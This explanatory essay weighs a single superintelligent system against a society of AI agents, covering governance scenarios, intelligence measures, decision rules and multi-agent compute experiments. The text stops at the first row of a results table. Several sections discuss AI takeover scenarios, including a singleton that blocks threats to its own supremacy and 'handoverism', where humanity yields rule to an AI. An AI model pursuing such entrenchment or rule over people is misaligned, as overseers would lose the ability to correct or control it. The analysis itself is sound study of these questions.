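# One superintelligent system or a society of AI systems: which is better, and by what standard

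## What exactly is being compared?

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually all domains. Several companies are trying to build one, and people who think they may succeed disagree about the form it will or should take. Some expect or want a single AI system that ends up in control. Others want many AI systems, with different owners and purposes, that cooperate and compete much as people and firms do now. The disagreement draws on political theory as much as on computer science. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who supplied much of its vocabulary, was already writing about it in the early 2000s.

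For a long time, mostly philosophers and AI safety researchers discussed this question. In October 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, discussed it with his staff. *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* (The Information) reports that he described three proposals for developing AI safely, just as the Trump administration was setting up its first system for policing developers of superintelligence. *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026), from the Chinese outlet Huxiu, relays that report and lists the proposals: an international regulator like the International Atomic Energy Agency, a merger of the main AI laboratories, or a single firm so far ahead that it can stop its rivals from continuing. Altman opposed the dominant firm and leaned towards the regulator. He also told staff that OpenAI could not let itself fall behind competitors such as Anthropic in the meantime.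 An interview with him, *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), appeared ten days after the report.

The writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *Two AI Futures to Choose From*, contrasts a "Singleton" future, in which safety comes from the flawless design of one system, with a "Plural" one, in which it comes from billions of people having capable AI of their own. He thinks history favours plural societies and puts the burden of proof on anyone who says AI is different. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, think the "single, titanic mind" of older writing will almost certainly never arrive. Yet some of the people building AI seem resigned to rule by one system. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes an employee of a large AI laboratory who sees no other course for humanity than rule by an AI, hopefully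 a benevolent one, and who prefers that to extinction. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, calls this view "AI handoverism" and cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community supports it. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had rejected it the week before.

These people are not all addressing the same question. Altman's three routes concern who can stop whom. Evans and colleagues are mainly interested in how intelligence grows and how its parts fit together, while Teslo and Williams want to know whether humans keep the final say. Someone could agree with Evans and colleagues that intelligence is entirely social and still want one world authority over all of it.

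### Models, instances and agents

Counting AI systems is harder than counting people, because the same AI can run in many places at once. Developers make a modern AI system by training a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a vast number of adjustable values. Training sets these values, which then stay fixed in today's systems. Here, "base model" means the trained network, though engineers often use the term only for the network before its final rounds of training. An instance is one running copy of the base model. Two instances of the same base model have identical values but may know different things. One may be reading a contract while the other looks for a bug in a program, and neither learns what the other has seen unless a message passes between them.

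Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI* that an operator can copy an AI's memory state, the digital equivalent of its lifetime experience, as well as its program, and can pause, back up or restart instances as demand requires. No human organisation can do these things with its staff.

An agent is an instance with a goal, some tools and permission to act for many steps on its own. It chooses an action, observes the result and chooses again. In a single-agent system, one instance does all the reasoning in one sequence. In a multi-agent system, several instances reason separately and exchange messages. The number of agents can change during a task, so a single-agent system can become a multi-agent one. Evans and colleagues describe agents that respond to a hard problem by starting copies of themselves, giving each a subtask and combining the results. A copy that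 gets stuck can do the same.

### What a singleton is

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". This agency could prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. By this definition, even a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach.

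The definition is otherwise very loose. A democratic world republic or a world dictatorship could qualify. A friendly superintelligent machine would count if no other entity could threaten it or thwart its plans, as would an uploaded human mind that had made itself superintelligent and taken over. Two of Bostrom's examples have nobody in charge. In one, all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures come to hold the same basic values, and he would treat those values, together with everyone who holds them, as an agency. The other is a moral code that enforces itself, for example by requiring its followers to favour one another. Once enough agents have adopted such a code and can check who complies, the holdouts do better by joining, and the code can spread to everyone. If it prescribes enough to coordinate behaviour across world society, Bostrom counts the result as a singleton.

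"One agency" is an odd description of these examples, which need share only the ability to solve global coordination problems. For Bostrom, this ability is the main attraction of a singleton, and the main danger is that a bad one would bring down a whole civilisation. Defining a singleton by what it can do also makes it unclear in some cases whether one exists. A treaty that most states obey most of the time does not create a singleton, while one that no state could break with impunity probably does, and many possible treaties fall between the two.

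Whether Altman's preferred regulator would be a singleton depends on how much power it had. If it could inspect laboratories but could not compel a determined great power, the world would remain multipolar, meaning that several agencies hold power at the highest level and none can overrule the rest. If it could shut down any laboratory anywhere, even against the local government's wishes, and nobody could abolish it, it would have gone a long way towards being a singleton. Someone can therefore oppose a single superintelligence and still support a single final authority.

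Bostrom writes that a singleton "need not be monolithic". It could contain an enormous variety of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, and those agents or their representatives could decide what it should aim for. Even a superintelligent machine acting as the singleton might be almost undetectable in daily life, enforcing only a few background conditions such as security. It might also use evolutionary algorithms to increase its internal diversity.

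Current writing often uses "singleton" more narrowly than Bostrom does. In *Possible Futures*, which maps the outcomes of advanced AI, Borretti (2026) asks whether there will be a singleton, a pantheon or an ecology of superintelligences, and describes the singleton as "a single mind that is individually sovereign over everyone else". Borretti lists separately a "World State", in which a superintelligence takes over the world and obeys a human operator. Under Bostrom's definition this is also a singleton, because the definition applies whether a person, a parliament or a machine makes the final decisions. Teslo and Williams treat that difference as nearly the whole issue.

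### Final power and internal organisation

The debate conflates how many agencies hold final power with whether an AI system reasons as one agent or as many. Either answer can change without the other. An agent that forks into a thousand copies and merges their results an hour later changes its internal organisation twice without changing the distribution of power. If two laboratories merge, there is one fewer contender for power, though every machine may keep running as before.

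| | The AI reasons as one agent | The AI reasons as many agents |
|---|---|---|
| **One agency holds final power** | A unified machine that nobody can threaten | A million instances of one model under one unchallengeable owner, or a world republic of independent AI systems |
| **Several agencies hold final power** | A few unified systems, each the property of a different rival | Rival firms or states, each with its own population of agents |

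When most people hear "one superintelligence", they picture a unified machine in control. This is the Singleton that Naam and Borretti describe, and roughly what Teslo's acquaintance expects to live under. It is a rather special case, because it requires an extreme answer to both questions.

A firm that had outrun every rival would be unlikely to run only one copy of its model. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which combines better hardware, larger investment and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. Ten more years at that rate would multiply it by ten billion, so for every instance that can run today, a firm could in principle run more instances than there are people on Earth. The trend may well not last that long, but even a fraction of that growth means that a world with one model and one owner could contain a huge number of instances. They might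 also be easy to control centrally. Human organisations need layers of management partly because people communicate slowly, whereas copies of one agent could exchange information at very high bandwidth, and an AI chief executive could almost literally talk to every employee. Genewein and colleagues deliberately avoid deciding whether such a population is one agent or a million. They allow a single superintelligence to consist of millions of instances, and they set the threshold for superintelligence so high that how the agents are counted makes no difference to whether it is met.

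Bostrom's world republic is in the same cell of the table as the million copies, but life in it would be very different, because its members have their own purposes while the copies serve their owner's. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to tell such cases apart. It gives a society of AI agents four properties: its members have individualised objectives, which they can pursue even against one another or the system as a whole; they are bound by shared rules; each makes its own decisions; and a great many of them are in contact over a long period.

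Lee and colleagues give a coding system with a planner, an executor and a reviewer as an example of something that does not qualify as a society. The agents have different jobs but exist only to produce the code, so the system as a whole "remains the minimal unit of independent action". A market of traders can qualify even if every trader wants profit, because each wants its own. Trading algorithms that rigidly execute a fixed strategy do not qualify, and Lee and colleagues would call them a society of the firms that operate them. Commercial chatbots do not qualify either, because they serve billions of users but form no lasting relationships with one another. By this standard, no AI society exists yet. People commonly use "a society of AI systems" more loosely, for any set of interacting systems with their own goals, information or roles, which would include the coding team. The looser sense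 is convenient, but it makes it easy to praise a society for virtues that only the strict kind could have, such as having members who can refuse to go along.

The requirement of shared rules also raises the question of who holds final power, because somebody runs the platform on which the agents meet and decides what happens to those who break its rules. If every AI system in the world operated under one such platform, and no coalition of members or outsiders could overturn it, even an active society of agents would have a singleton over it.

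With several final powers, the simplest arrangement is a handful of rivals who each own one unified system. Each system may be as single-minded as the one in the classic picture, and the only plurality is among the owners. The arrangement closest to the present has rival owners who each run many agents. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic compete with one another, and each serves its models as many parallel instances. Evans and colleagues extrapolate from this to eight billion people interacting with hundreds of billions of agents, and eventually trillions. Genewein and colleagues consider economies in which auctions and price signals coordinate the agents and no participant understands the whole.

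General ability might first appear in such a network. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a system about as capable as a typical person across most cognitive tasks. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a "patchwork AGI", in which a network of agents with complementary skills has that breadth but no single agent does. This requires standard protocols that let agents from different makers communicate. It also requires cheap deployment, because if agents stay expensive to deploy, the network stays sparse and general ability comes later. A patchwork AGI would not be a single machine, and it would quite possibly have no single owner.

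Another set of labels describes how power could be distributed. In 2026 the AI researcher Beren Millidge contrasted "AI monotheism", in which one AGI ends up controlling everything, with "AI polytheism", in which many AIs of roughly comparable power coexist, either in a fairly stable balance or at least for a long time. He describes polytheism as a scale running from an oligopoly, in which a few distinct AIs compete, to a "fully diluted" world of almost infinitely many AIs, organised as a market society or caught in a harsher struggle for resources. Game theory is useful when a few rivals can watch one another and form alliances, but economics and evolutionary theory become more useful when the population is so large that no single member's choice matters much.

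Millidge's monotheism is narrower than Bostrom's singleton, which could be a world republic. Millidge's polytheism can also overlap with a singleton. If billions of AIs traded peacefully under one unbreakable legal order, their society would look polytheistic to them but would still have a single agency at the top.

Evidence on one of these two questions does not settle the other. If a team of agents solves more problems in experiments than one agent working alone, that is no argument for rival owners, because a monopolist can run the team. Similarly, historical evidence that divided power governs better than unchecked power does not help an engineer decide whether to split a task among ten instances. Evans and colleagues move quickly from one question to the other. They begin with reasoning as a social process and end with the demand that "power must check power". The demand may be right,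 but they support it by appealing to the founders of the United States, not with their findings about how AI models reason.

### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

"Superintelligence" can also mean different things. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished three forms, which the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but so much faster that the outside world would seem very slow to it. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent", according to EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence*, a difference likened to the gap between people and other animals. EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* describes the third form as many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing cognitive system across many very general domains.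 Adding members or organising them better improves a collective superintelligence.

Corporations are a familiar approximation of the collective form of superintelligence. The LessWrong article *are corporations superintelligent* gives the examples of designing a whole smartphone and running thousands of coffee shops at once. Corporations can do this work because it breaks down into human-sized pieces, but no number of employees could write an operating system in one minute or play great chess at one second a move. Bostrom reserves the term "superintelligence" for systems much more powerful than any current human group. Genewein and colleagues also define superintelligence by comparison with human groups. They require it to reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and to do it in perhaps a tenth of the time.

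Each form suits different tasks. Someone who thinks ten times faster will find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side will find it only a little sooner than one. The reading-group guide concludes from such differences that a speed intelligence should match or beat a comparable collective one at every task, since the collective needs tasks that can be divided and has to spend resources on communication between its parts. One objection is that groups contain people with different knowledge and approaches. The guide answers that one fast system could try different approaches in turn. This is plausible if the system can think in different ways, but less so if it keeps returning to its first idea.

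Of Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence, only the collective form requires many reasoners, and even that form leaves open who owns them or who could overrule them. Starting with one form also doesn't settle which will come later. Bostrom distinguishes a form's direct reach, the tasks it can do itself, from its indirect reach, which includes whatever it could do by first inventing something better suited. He thinks all three have the same indirect reach, because each could eventually build the others. A society of AI systems might therefore design a unified mind that replaces it, or a unified mind might create a society to work on a problem that requires one.

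## What could "better" mean here?

Anyone who claims that one superintelligent system would be better or worse than many first needs to specify at what, for whom, over what period, and with what held equal.

Philosophers often treat a comparison as a three-part relation, in which A is better than B with respect to some consideration V. Some of them hold that a comparison makes no sense without this "covering consideration", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*. Context usually supplies it in conversation, but often doesn't when people compare one superintelligent system with a society of AI systems. A chemist who wants new drugs and a lawyer who fears tyranny can agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about which arrangement is better.

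Which outcome is better depends just as much on whose interests count. A firm that owned the only superintelligence might benefit greatly while everyone else lost their say in public decisions. Those whose interests count could include people not yet born and perhaps the AI systems themselves.

Which of two agents is better can depend on the period over which we compare them. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) describes two agents that earn rewards in repeated rounds. The first quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 a round. The second explores for 80 rounds, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds the first is ahead by about 90 to 36, but the second catches up at round 640 and leads from then on.

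People also disagree, often without noticing, about what the comparison should hold equal. The laboratory employee whom Teslo quotes prefers rule by a benevolent AI to extinction, the worst alternative, but does not compare it with a plural world that works. Safety effort is also hard to hold equal. Suppose that only 1,000 people know how to make an AI system safe. One project could employ all of them, while ten rivals would have 100 each. Giving every rival 1,000 experts ignores a disadvantage of plurality, but assuming that the single project would hire all 1,000 may ignore a disadvantage of monopoly, because a project without rivals or critics may see less reason to hire them. The comparison should also specify compute and starting conditions, because a society that begins with ten equal members differs from one that begins with one powerful member and nine weak ones.

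### Seven criteria

At least seven criteria appear in the debate, some of them much easier to measure than others.

| Criterion | What it means | How someone could measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Problem-solving per unit of compute | How much a system solves with a fixed compute budget, the amount of computation allowed for a task | Share of tasks solved with equal numbers of tokens or operations |
| Reliability | How rarely the system fails at work it can normally do | Failure rate over repeated runs and in unfamiliar conditions |
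| Risk of catastrophe | The probability of a loss from which civilisation could not recover | Forecasts, models of how accidents unfold, records of near misses |
| Correctability | How easily people can notice a mistake and stop, repair or replace the system | Time from fault to repair; success rate of shutdown drills |
| Spread of power and legitimacy | How many parties can refuse or remove a decision-maker, and whether the governed have good reason to accept its authority | Concentration of ownership and compute; elections, rights of appeal, surveys of consent |
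| Room for different values | How far people with conflicting ideals can each live by their own | Range of ways of life that survive; cost of opting out |
| Welfare of the AI systems | How well things go for the AI systems themselves, if they have any welfare | No accepted measure |

A more reliable system can still carry a greater risk of catastrophe. A system that makes small mistakes every day may be quite safe, while one that fails once in a million decisions may be intolerable if that failure kills everyone. Engineers can estimate the rate of small mistakes by counting them. They can't do this for a failure that kills everyone, so estimates of that risk depend on forecasts and on models whose assumptions people dispute.

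Power and legitimacy share a row because people usually invoke them together, but one can also change without the other. If two dictators split the world between them, power would be slightly less concentrated than under one, but their rule would be no more legitimate. An elected world government would concentrate power and might still be legitimate. Ability alone does not confer legitimacy and can even undermine it. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, relays Henry Kissinger's worry that democratic decision-making is in trouble if it relies on a system that is supposedly superior to humans but cannot explain its decisions.

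Official lists of criteria include only some of these standards. Müller cites seven requirements for trustworthy AI that an expert group drew up for the European Union in 2019: human oversight, technical robustness, privacy and data governance, transparency, fairness, well-being and accountability. Oversight and robustness correspond roughly to correctability and reliability. The list is meant for judging AI systems one at a time, and none of its headings concerns how many organisations should control them.

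The criteria also bear on different parts of the question. Problem-solving per unit of compute and much of reliability depend mainly on how an AI system is organised internally. Legitimacy and room for different values depend mainly on who holds final power. Risk of catastrophe and correctability depend on both. The welfare of AI systems depends partly on how many of them have welfare, and whether the number of minds matters morally is a separate dispute.

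Unlike the other criteria, correctability matters mostly because it helps satisfy the rest. An arrangement that starts out mediocre but can still be repaired may overtake one that starts well but ends in lock-in, a state in which values or institutions can no longer be changed. Correctability therefore deserves more weight the more likely the first design is to be wrong.

### The Legg-Hutter measure of universal intelligence

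Problem-solving has the most precise definition of the seven. Legg and Hutter collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and computer scientists. They summarized what the definitions had in common as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, then expressed this mathematically.

In their framework an agent, π, exchanges signals with an environment, μ. The environment sends an observation and a reward, the agent chooses an action, and the cycle repeats. The agent's goal is always to collect reward, but the environment determines what earns it, so a chess game, a puzzle and a business can all be environments. The total reward available in any environment is at most 1. The agent's universal intelligence, Υ(π), is then

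Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum covers every environment that a computer could in principle simulate and that keeps total reward within the limit. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a long random string has high complexity. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so an environment that needs ten more bits than another gets 1/1,024 as much weight.

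Suppose, for example, that there are only two environments, of complexity 3 and 6, with weights 1/8 and 1/64. Agent A earns 0.9 in the simple environment and 0.1 in the complex one, while agent B earns 0.5 and 1.0. B has the higher plain average (0.75 versus 0.5), but A has the higher universal intelligence (about 0.114 versus 0.078) because the simple environment has eight times the weight of the complex one.

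Legg and Hutter have to weight environments unequally, since nobody can spread equal weight over infinitely many of them. They give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data is preferable. Nearly everyone asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) reject this step. They accept that simplicity can be well defined for algorithms, but know of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler environments are more likely to be real. This matters because the world in which superintelligence arrives will be extremely complex and so get little weight, which means an agent could do badly in it and lose almost nothing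 from its score.

It is also hard to build a practical test from this measure, because no program can calculate K exactly for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe the measure as "only asymptotically computable". K also depends on the reference machine, the idealised computer on which the programs run. Changing the machine alters K by at most a fixed number of bits, but each bit halves or doubles a weight, so the change can alter how the agents rank. Genewein and colleagues, whose threshold for superintelligence is inspired by this measure, do not apply it literally. They suggest that anyone who finds "all computable tasks" too broad could restrict or reweight the set towards tasks of present and future human interest, though someone would have to decide which tasks those are.

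Legg and Hutter's measure deliberately omits efficiency. They argue that a smaller brain would not make a rat with human-level abilities more intelligent than a human. An agent that worked from an enormous table of stored answers would get full credit. They regard intelligence per unit of computation as a key goal for the field but a separate quantity. Consciousness counts only to the extent that it affects performance. The measure also has no term for the harm an agent does to others in pursuit of reward, for who controls it, or for whether anyone can switch it off. A very high score would therefore be compatible with either the best or the worst futures described in this debate.

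### Scoring a society as one agent

The formula assumes a single agent with a single stream of rewards. A coding team fits if we treat the team as one agent and the finished program as its action. A society in the strict sense of Lee and colleagues does not fit, because its members have their own objectives. When two traders bargain over a price, for example, a better price for one is a worse price for the other. The society has no score until somebody decides whose reward to count or how to add the rewards together.

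Even with an agreed reward, a group's score depends on how its members combine. In *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence*, Alexander, Du and colleagues (2023) studied a group that uses a lottery at the start of each task to pick one member, who acts for the whole group until the task ends. They proved that the group's score equals the average of its members' scores, weighted by each member's chance of selection. If three equally likely members score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the group scores 0.5. Alexander and colleagues find this design attractive partly because the members' weaknesses cannot compound one another, but their strengths cannot either, so the group never scores higher than its best member.

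The same members can get different results under other rules. If three agents each answer correctly 80 percent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 89.6 percent of the time. In *Measurements of collective machine intelligence*, Halmes (2013) simulated groups that vote and divide up tasks to test whether a group can be significantly more intelligent than its most intelligent member, and whether members can worsen one another's performance. A society's intelligence therefore depends on the rules by which its members act together.

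Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Superminds Test*, put this dependence into their definition. Collective intelligence is present when

g(f₁, …, fₙ, I) > max fᵢ(x)

Here fᵢ(x) is what member i produces alone on task x, and g is what the group produces under the interaction structure I, which covers who reads and answers whom. The group has to beat its best member, not just its average one. A million agents that never read one another's messages are still separate agents, however capable each is. When Li and colleagues tested a social platform with more than two million AI agents, it did not outperform individual frontier models.

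A group can beat its best member without making good use of computation. A thousand agents could pass this test and still do worse than one system given a thousand times the compute.

### Choosing under risk

Nobody knows how either arrangement would turn out, so a person who has settled on a criterion still needs a rule for comparing options whose outcomes are uncertain. Decision theory describes the problem with a set of options, a set of possible states of the world, and a number, w(c, s), for how good option c would be in state s.

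In an example with invented numbers, one superintelligent system yields 100 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, while a society of AI systems yields 50 for certain.

Dominance is the least controversial rule, and almost everyone accepts it. It rejects an option if another is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. Neither option dominates here, because the single system is better if it works and the society is better if the single system fails. If the single system yielded 60 even when it failed, it would dominate the society.

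Expected value multiplies each outcome by its probability and adds the results. This gives the single system 60 and the society 50. Dominitz and Manski note that the Legg-Hutter measure has this form, with simplicity weights as the probabilities, so anyone who ranks agents by it has already chosen a rule for handling risk.

A person can also calculate expected value using utility, a number for how much an outcome matters, instead of the raw benefit. With a square-root utility, 100 is worth 10 and 50 is worth about 7.07, so doubling the benefit adds only about 41 percent to its worth. That would suit someone who thinks the first gains, such as ending hunger, matter more than later ones. The single system now scores 0.6 × 10 = 6, below the society's 7.07, and would need a chance of success above about 71 percent to win, compared with 50 percent on the raw numbers. Someone who thinks that nearly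 all the value lies in the very best futures would instead choose a utility that rises faster than the benefit, and would favour the single system even more strongly than the raw numbers do.

The maximin rule compares only the worst cases, which are 0 for the single system and 50 for the society, and selects the society. It doesn't use probabilities, so it would select the society even if the single system had a 99.9 percent chance of success. Minimax regret, a less pessimistic rule, selects the option whose largest regret is smallest. An option's regret in a given state is the gap between its result and the best result available in that state. The society's regret is 50 if the single system works, and the single system's regret is 50 if it fails, so the two options tie.

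A cap on catastrophe excludes every option whose chance of disaster exceeds some limit, then applies another rule to the rest. A limit of 5 percent would exclude the single system, which has a 40 percent chance of yielding 0, if 0 means a catastrophe rather than a disappointing result. The cap fits the widespread feeling that some risks should not be traded against benefits. But it excludes an option with a 5.1 percent chance of disaster and allows one with 4.9 percent, though the two are almost equally risky, and it can't be used to choose between options that all exceed the limit.

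| Rule | One system | Society | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Better if it works | Better if the one system fails | Neither |
| Expected value | 60 | 50 | One system |
| Expected square-root utility | 6 | 7.07 | Society |
| Worst case | 0 | 50 | Society |
| Largest regret | 50 | 50 | Tie |
| 5 percent cap on an outcome of 0 | 40 percent chance | No chance | Society |

Much of the apparent case for caution came from assuming that the society is guaranteed 50, which is the least realistic number in the example. Suppose instead that it has a 10 percent chance of collapsing to 0. Its expected value falls to 45 and its expected square-root utility to about 6.36, but neither change alters which option those rules favor. Both options now have a worst case of 0, so maximin no longer separates them, and the 5 percent cap excludes both. Minimax regret switches to the single system if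 there is any possible state in which the single system would have worked and the society collapses, because choosing the society in that state leads to a regret of 100.

Dominitz and Manski hold that no rule of this kind is best overall, and that decision theory does not rank one as more intelligent than another. They think intelligence lies more in listing the possible states realistically. A list that is too short expresses what they call "incredible certitude", a strong belief without a credible basis, while a list that is too long ignores real knowledge. Both errors are possible in this debate. Nobody has a record of past superintelligences from which to derive the 0.6, and someone who treats every imaginable disaster as equally possible will find that the worst-case rule no longer favors either option.

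### Aristotle's forms of government

Aristotle faced a similar comparison when he classified constitutions by how many people rule and whether they rule in the common interest or their own. Rule by one person is kingship when it serves the common interest and tyranny when it serves the ruler's. In the same way, rule by a few is aristocracy or oligarchy, and rule by many is polity (constitutional government) or democracy, by which he meant rule in the interest of the poor alone.

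Inoue's *Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence* (2026) applies this scheme to AI. A singleton is rule by one. It is a kingship if its developers succeed in aligning it with human values, and the result is tyranny or human extinction if they fail. If a few competing states or firms have superintelligence, that is rule by a few, and probably an oligarchy, because competition pushes each of them to neglect everyone else. An "ecosystem" of AI systems, people and companies that depend on one another is rule by many. It becomes a polity if coordination works and mob rule if it does not. Inoue judges this third scenario the most desirable.

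The scheme usefully separates the number of rulers from the quality of their rule, but much of Inoue's ranking comes from the definitions. Inoue defines the few as competitive and the many as interdependent, so the many predictably behave better. The mapping also fits Bostrom's wider notion of a singleton badly, because that notion includes a democratic world republic, which Aristotle would call rule by many.

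Aristotle thought the real difference between oligarchy and democracy was whether the rich or the poor ruled, and that the rich being few was an accident. He also distinguished rule for the common good from the rule of a master, who looks after a slave only because his position as master depends on the slave's survival. Inoue expects powerful AI systems to keep the ecosystem stable for a similar reason, because its collapse would threaten their own goals. Their concern would last as long as they needed the other members, and humans might not stay useful for long.

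Aristotle's ranking of governments resembles the invented gamble in that one ruler offers the widest range of outcomes and many rulers the narrowest. He ranked kingship best and tyranny worst, because he thought the corruption of the best form must be the worst. He considered corrupt rule by many the most bearable of the three corrupt forms. Someone who accepted all of this could still prefer one ruler or many, depending on how likely they thought corruption was and which decision rule they used for risk.

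### When the criteria conflict

The simplest way to combine several criteria is to score each arrangement on each one, multiply the scores by weights and add the results. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one system scores 9 for problem-solving and 3 for spread of power, while a society scores 6 and 7. The single system wins if problem-solving has more than four-sevenths of the total weight, and otherwise the society wins or ties. This method lets two people see when they disagree about a weight rather than a fact. But it assumes that a point for problem-solving and a point for spread of power measure the same quantity.

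The two arrangements may be incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. The philosopher Joseph Raz imagined a person choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither seems better. If the two were exactly equal, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, and it does not seem to be. This small-improvement argument also applies to AI. Suppose a world under one AI authority ends most disease in ten years, while a plural world takes thirty years but leaves people in charge of more of their own affairs. Someone may judge that neither world is better. Ending disease a month sooner in the first world would improve it but would hardly settle the choice, so the two worlds were not equal.

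Philosophers explain such cases differently. Chang argues in *The possibility of parity* (2002) that two options can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. Items on a par are still comparable, so Chang distinguishes parity from incomparability in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*. Others think "better" is vague, like "bald", and has borderline cases. Still others suspect that the options have a definite ranking but we know too little to find it. This last explanation would not remove the difficulty if the lawyer and the clarinettist would remain hard to rank even with full information, though it is appealing for AI, where so much is unknown.

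The explanation affects what a reasonable person may choose. If a justified choice must be at least as good as every alternative, nobody can justify choosing between incommensurable options. The economist Amartya Sen requires only that the chosen option not be worse than any other, which would permit either arrangement. Chang's position, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, allows a justified choice between options on a par but not between incomparable ones. A known problem with permissive rules is that a series of allowed choices can leave someone worse off. A person who may switch freely between music and law could leave a musical career for a legal one, then return to a slightly worse musical career than the one she left. One reply is that commitment to a career is valuable, so her first choice gives her a reason to stay. For world orders, the worry may instead be that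 the first choice gets locked in and can't be changed.

Some choices can be justified even when their outcomes are incommensurable. The philosopher Caspar Hare considered gambles between outcomes that are on a par. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether the world gets one AI authority or many, and a safety technique would slightly improve either. With the technique, heads brings the single authority and tails brings the many. Without it, the results are reversed. However the coin lands, using the technique gives an improved version of one arrangement instead of a plain version of the other, and the improvement is too small to make the first better than the second. Hare would still choose the gamble with the technique, because it guarantees an improved version of whichever arrangement results. On his view, a person who cannot rank the two arrangements has good reason to support work that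 would improve either.

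## With the same computing budget, does one AI agent or a team solve more?

A team of AI agents usually uses more computation than one agent, so a team that solves more problems may do so because of the extra computation rather than teamwork. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) shows how large this effect can be, using results that Choi and colleagues collected on 14 pairings of a model and a test. One copy of a model, answering once, was right 67.0 percent of the time on average. Five copies each wrote an answer before debating, and the most common of those answers was right 74.7 percent of the time. After the debate, accuracy fell to 71.5 percent, so the team's gain over one copy came from the additional answers, not the debate.

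A single-agent system can use a larger budget by running several instances separately and taking their most common answer, a method called "self-consistency". Researchers count this as single-agent because the instances exchange no messages. The system can also let one instance reason for longer. A team has to beat these methods, not just a single quick answer, before we can credit its structure.

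Researchers also disagree about what to count. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A debate among five agents over three rounds takes 15 calls to the model, and the agents use extra tokens to read one another's messages. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment, such a debate used as many tokens as about 22 separate answers. Someone who counted calls would compare it with only 15. Other researchers count money, running time, or only the tokens used for reasoning.

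The budgets don't always have to match exactly. If a single agent does at least as well as a team while using no more computing power, then using a team gave no advantage at that budget. To show an advantage, a team has to beat a single agent that had at least as much computing power.

### The data processing inequality

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, argue that a team with a fixed budget starts at a disadvantage because its members have to summarise their work for one another. In their argument, Y is the correct answer to a question, C is the single agent's full context (the question and all the reasoning it has written so far), and M is the set of messages that the team's members pass on. Since the agents write their messages from the context, M = g(C), where g is a process that may involve chance.

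The messages can therefore carry information about the answer only by way of C. By the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, no processing of C can add information about Y, so

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Here I(Y; C), the mutual information, measures how much knowing C reduces uncertainty about Y. The next step goes from information to errors. Take the best possible method for guessing the answer from M. An agent with access to C could write M itself and then apply the same method, which would give it exactly the same error rate. It may also have better methods, which use details that M leaves out. If P(C) and P(M) are the lowest error rates that anyone could achieve from C and from M, then

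P(C) ≤ P(M)

Suppose one agent reads a contract and sends another agent a half-page summary. The second agent cannot recover a clause that the summary omits, but the first can still look it up in the contract.

The proof assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of its context. Real models overlook facts in long texts, particularly in the middle, and irrelevant material distracts them. Tran and Kiela represent this by replacing C with a degraded version, C̃. The messages still cannot contain more information than C, but the theorem allows them to contain more than C̃. A team could then do better than a single agent by filtering or organising the material well.

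A more basic limitation is that the proof does not include the token budget. The statement of a chess problem contains all the information needed to solve it, so the only difficulty is computing the answer. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves a similar theorem for agents that all receive the same prompt, and points out that the theorem does not show whether debate or voting works better with the same amount of computation. Communication between those agents adds no information, but it is one way to use computation, and only experiments can show whether it is a good one.

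Tran and Kiela tested "multi-hop" questions, which require several facts in succession, such as which river runs through the city where a certain author was born. They took the questions from two collections, FRAMES and MuSiQue, and used the models Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The budget limited thinking tokens, which are those used for intermediate reasoning, and did not count prompts or final answers. A single agent could use the whole budget, while each of five team designs had to divide it among its members. Debate and a team with specialised roles were the strongest team designs overall.

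| Limit on thinking tokens | One agent | Debate | Specialised roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.290 | 0.370 | 0.363 |
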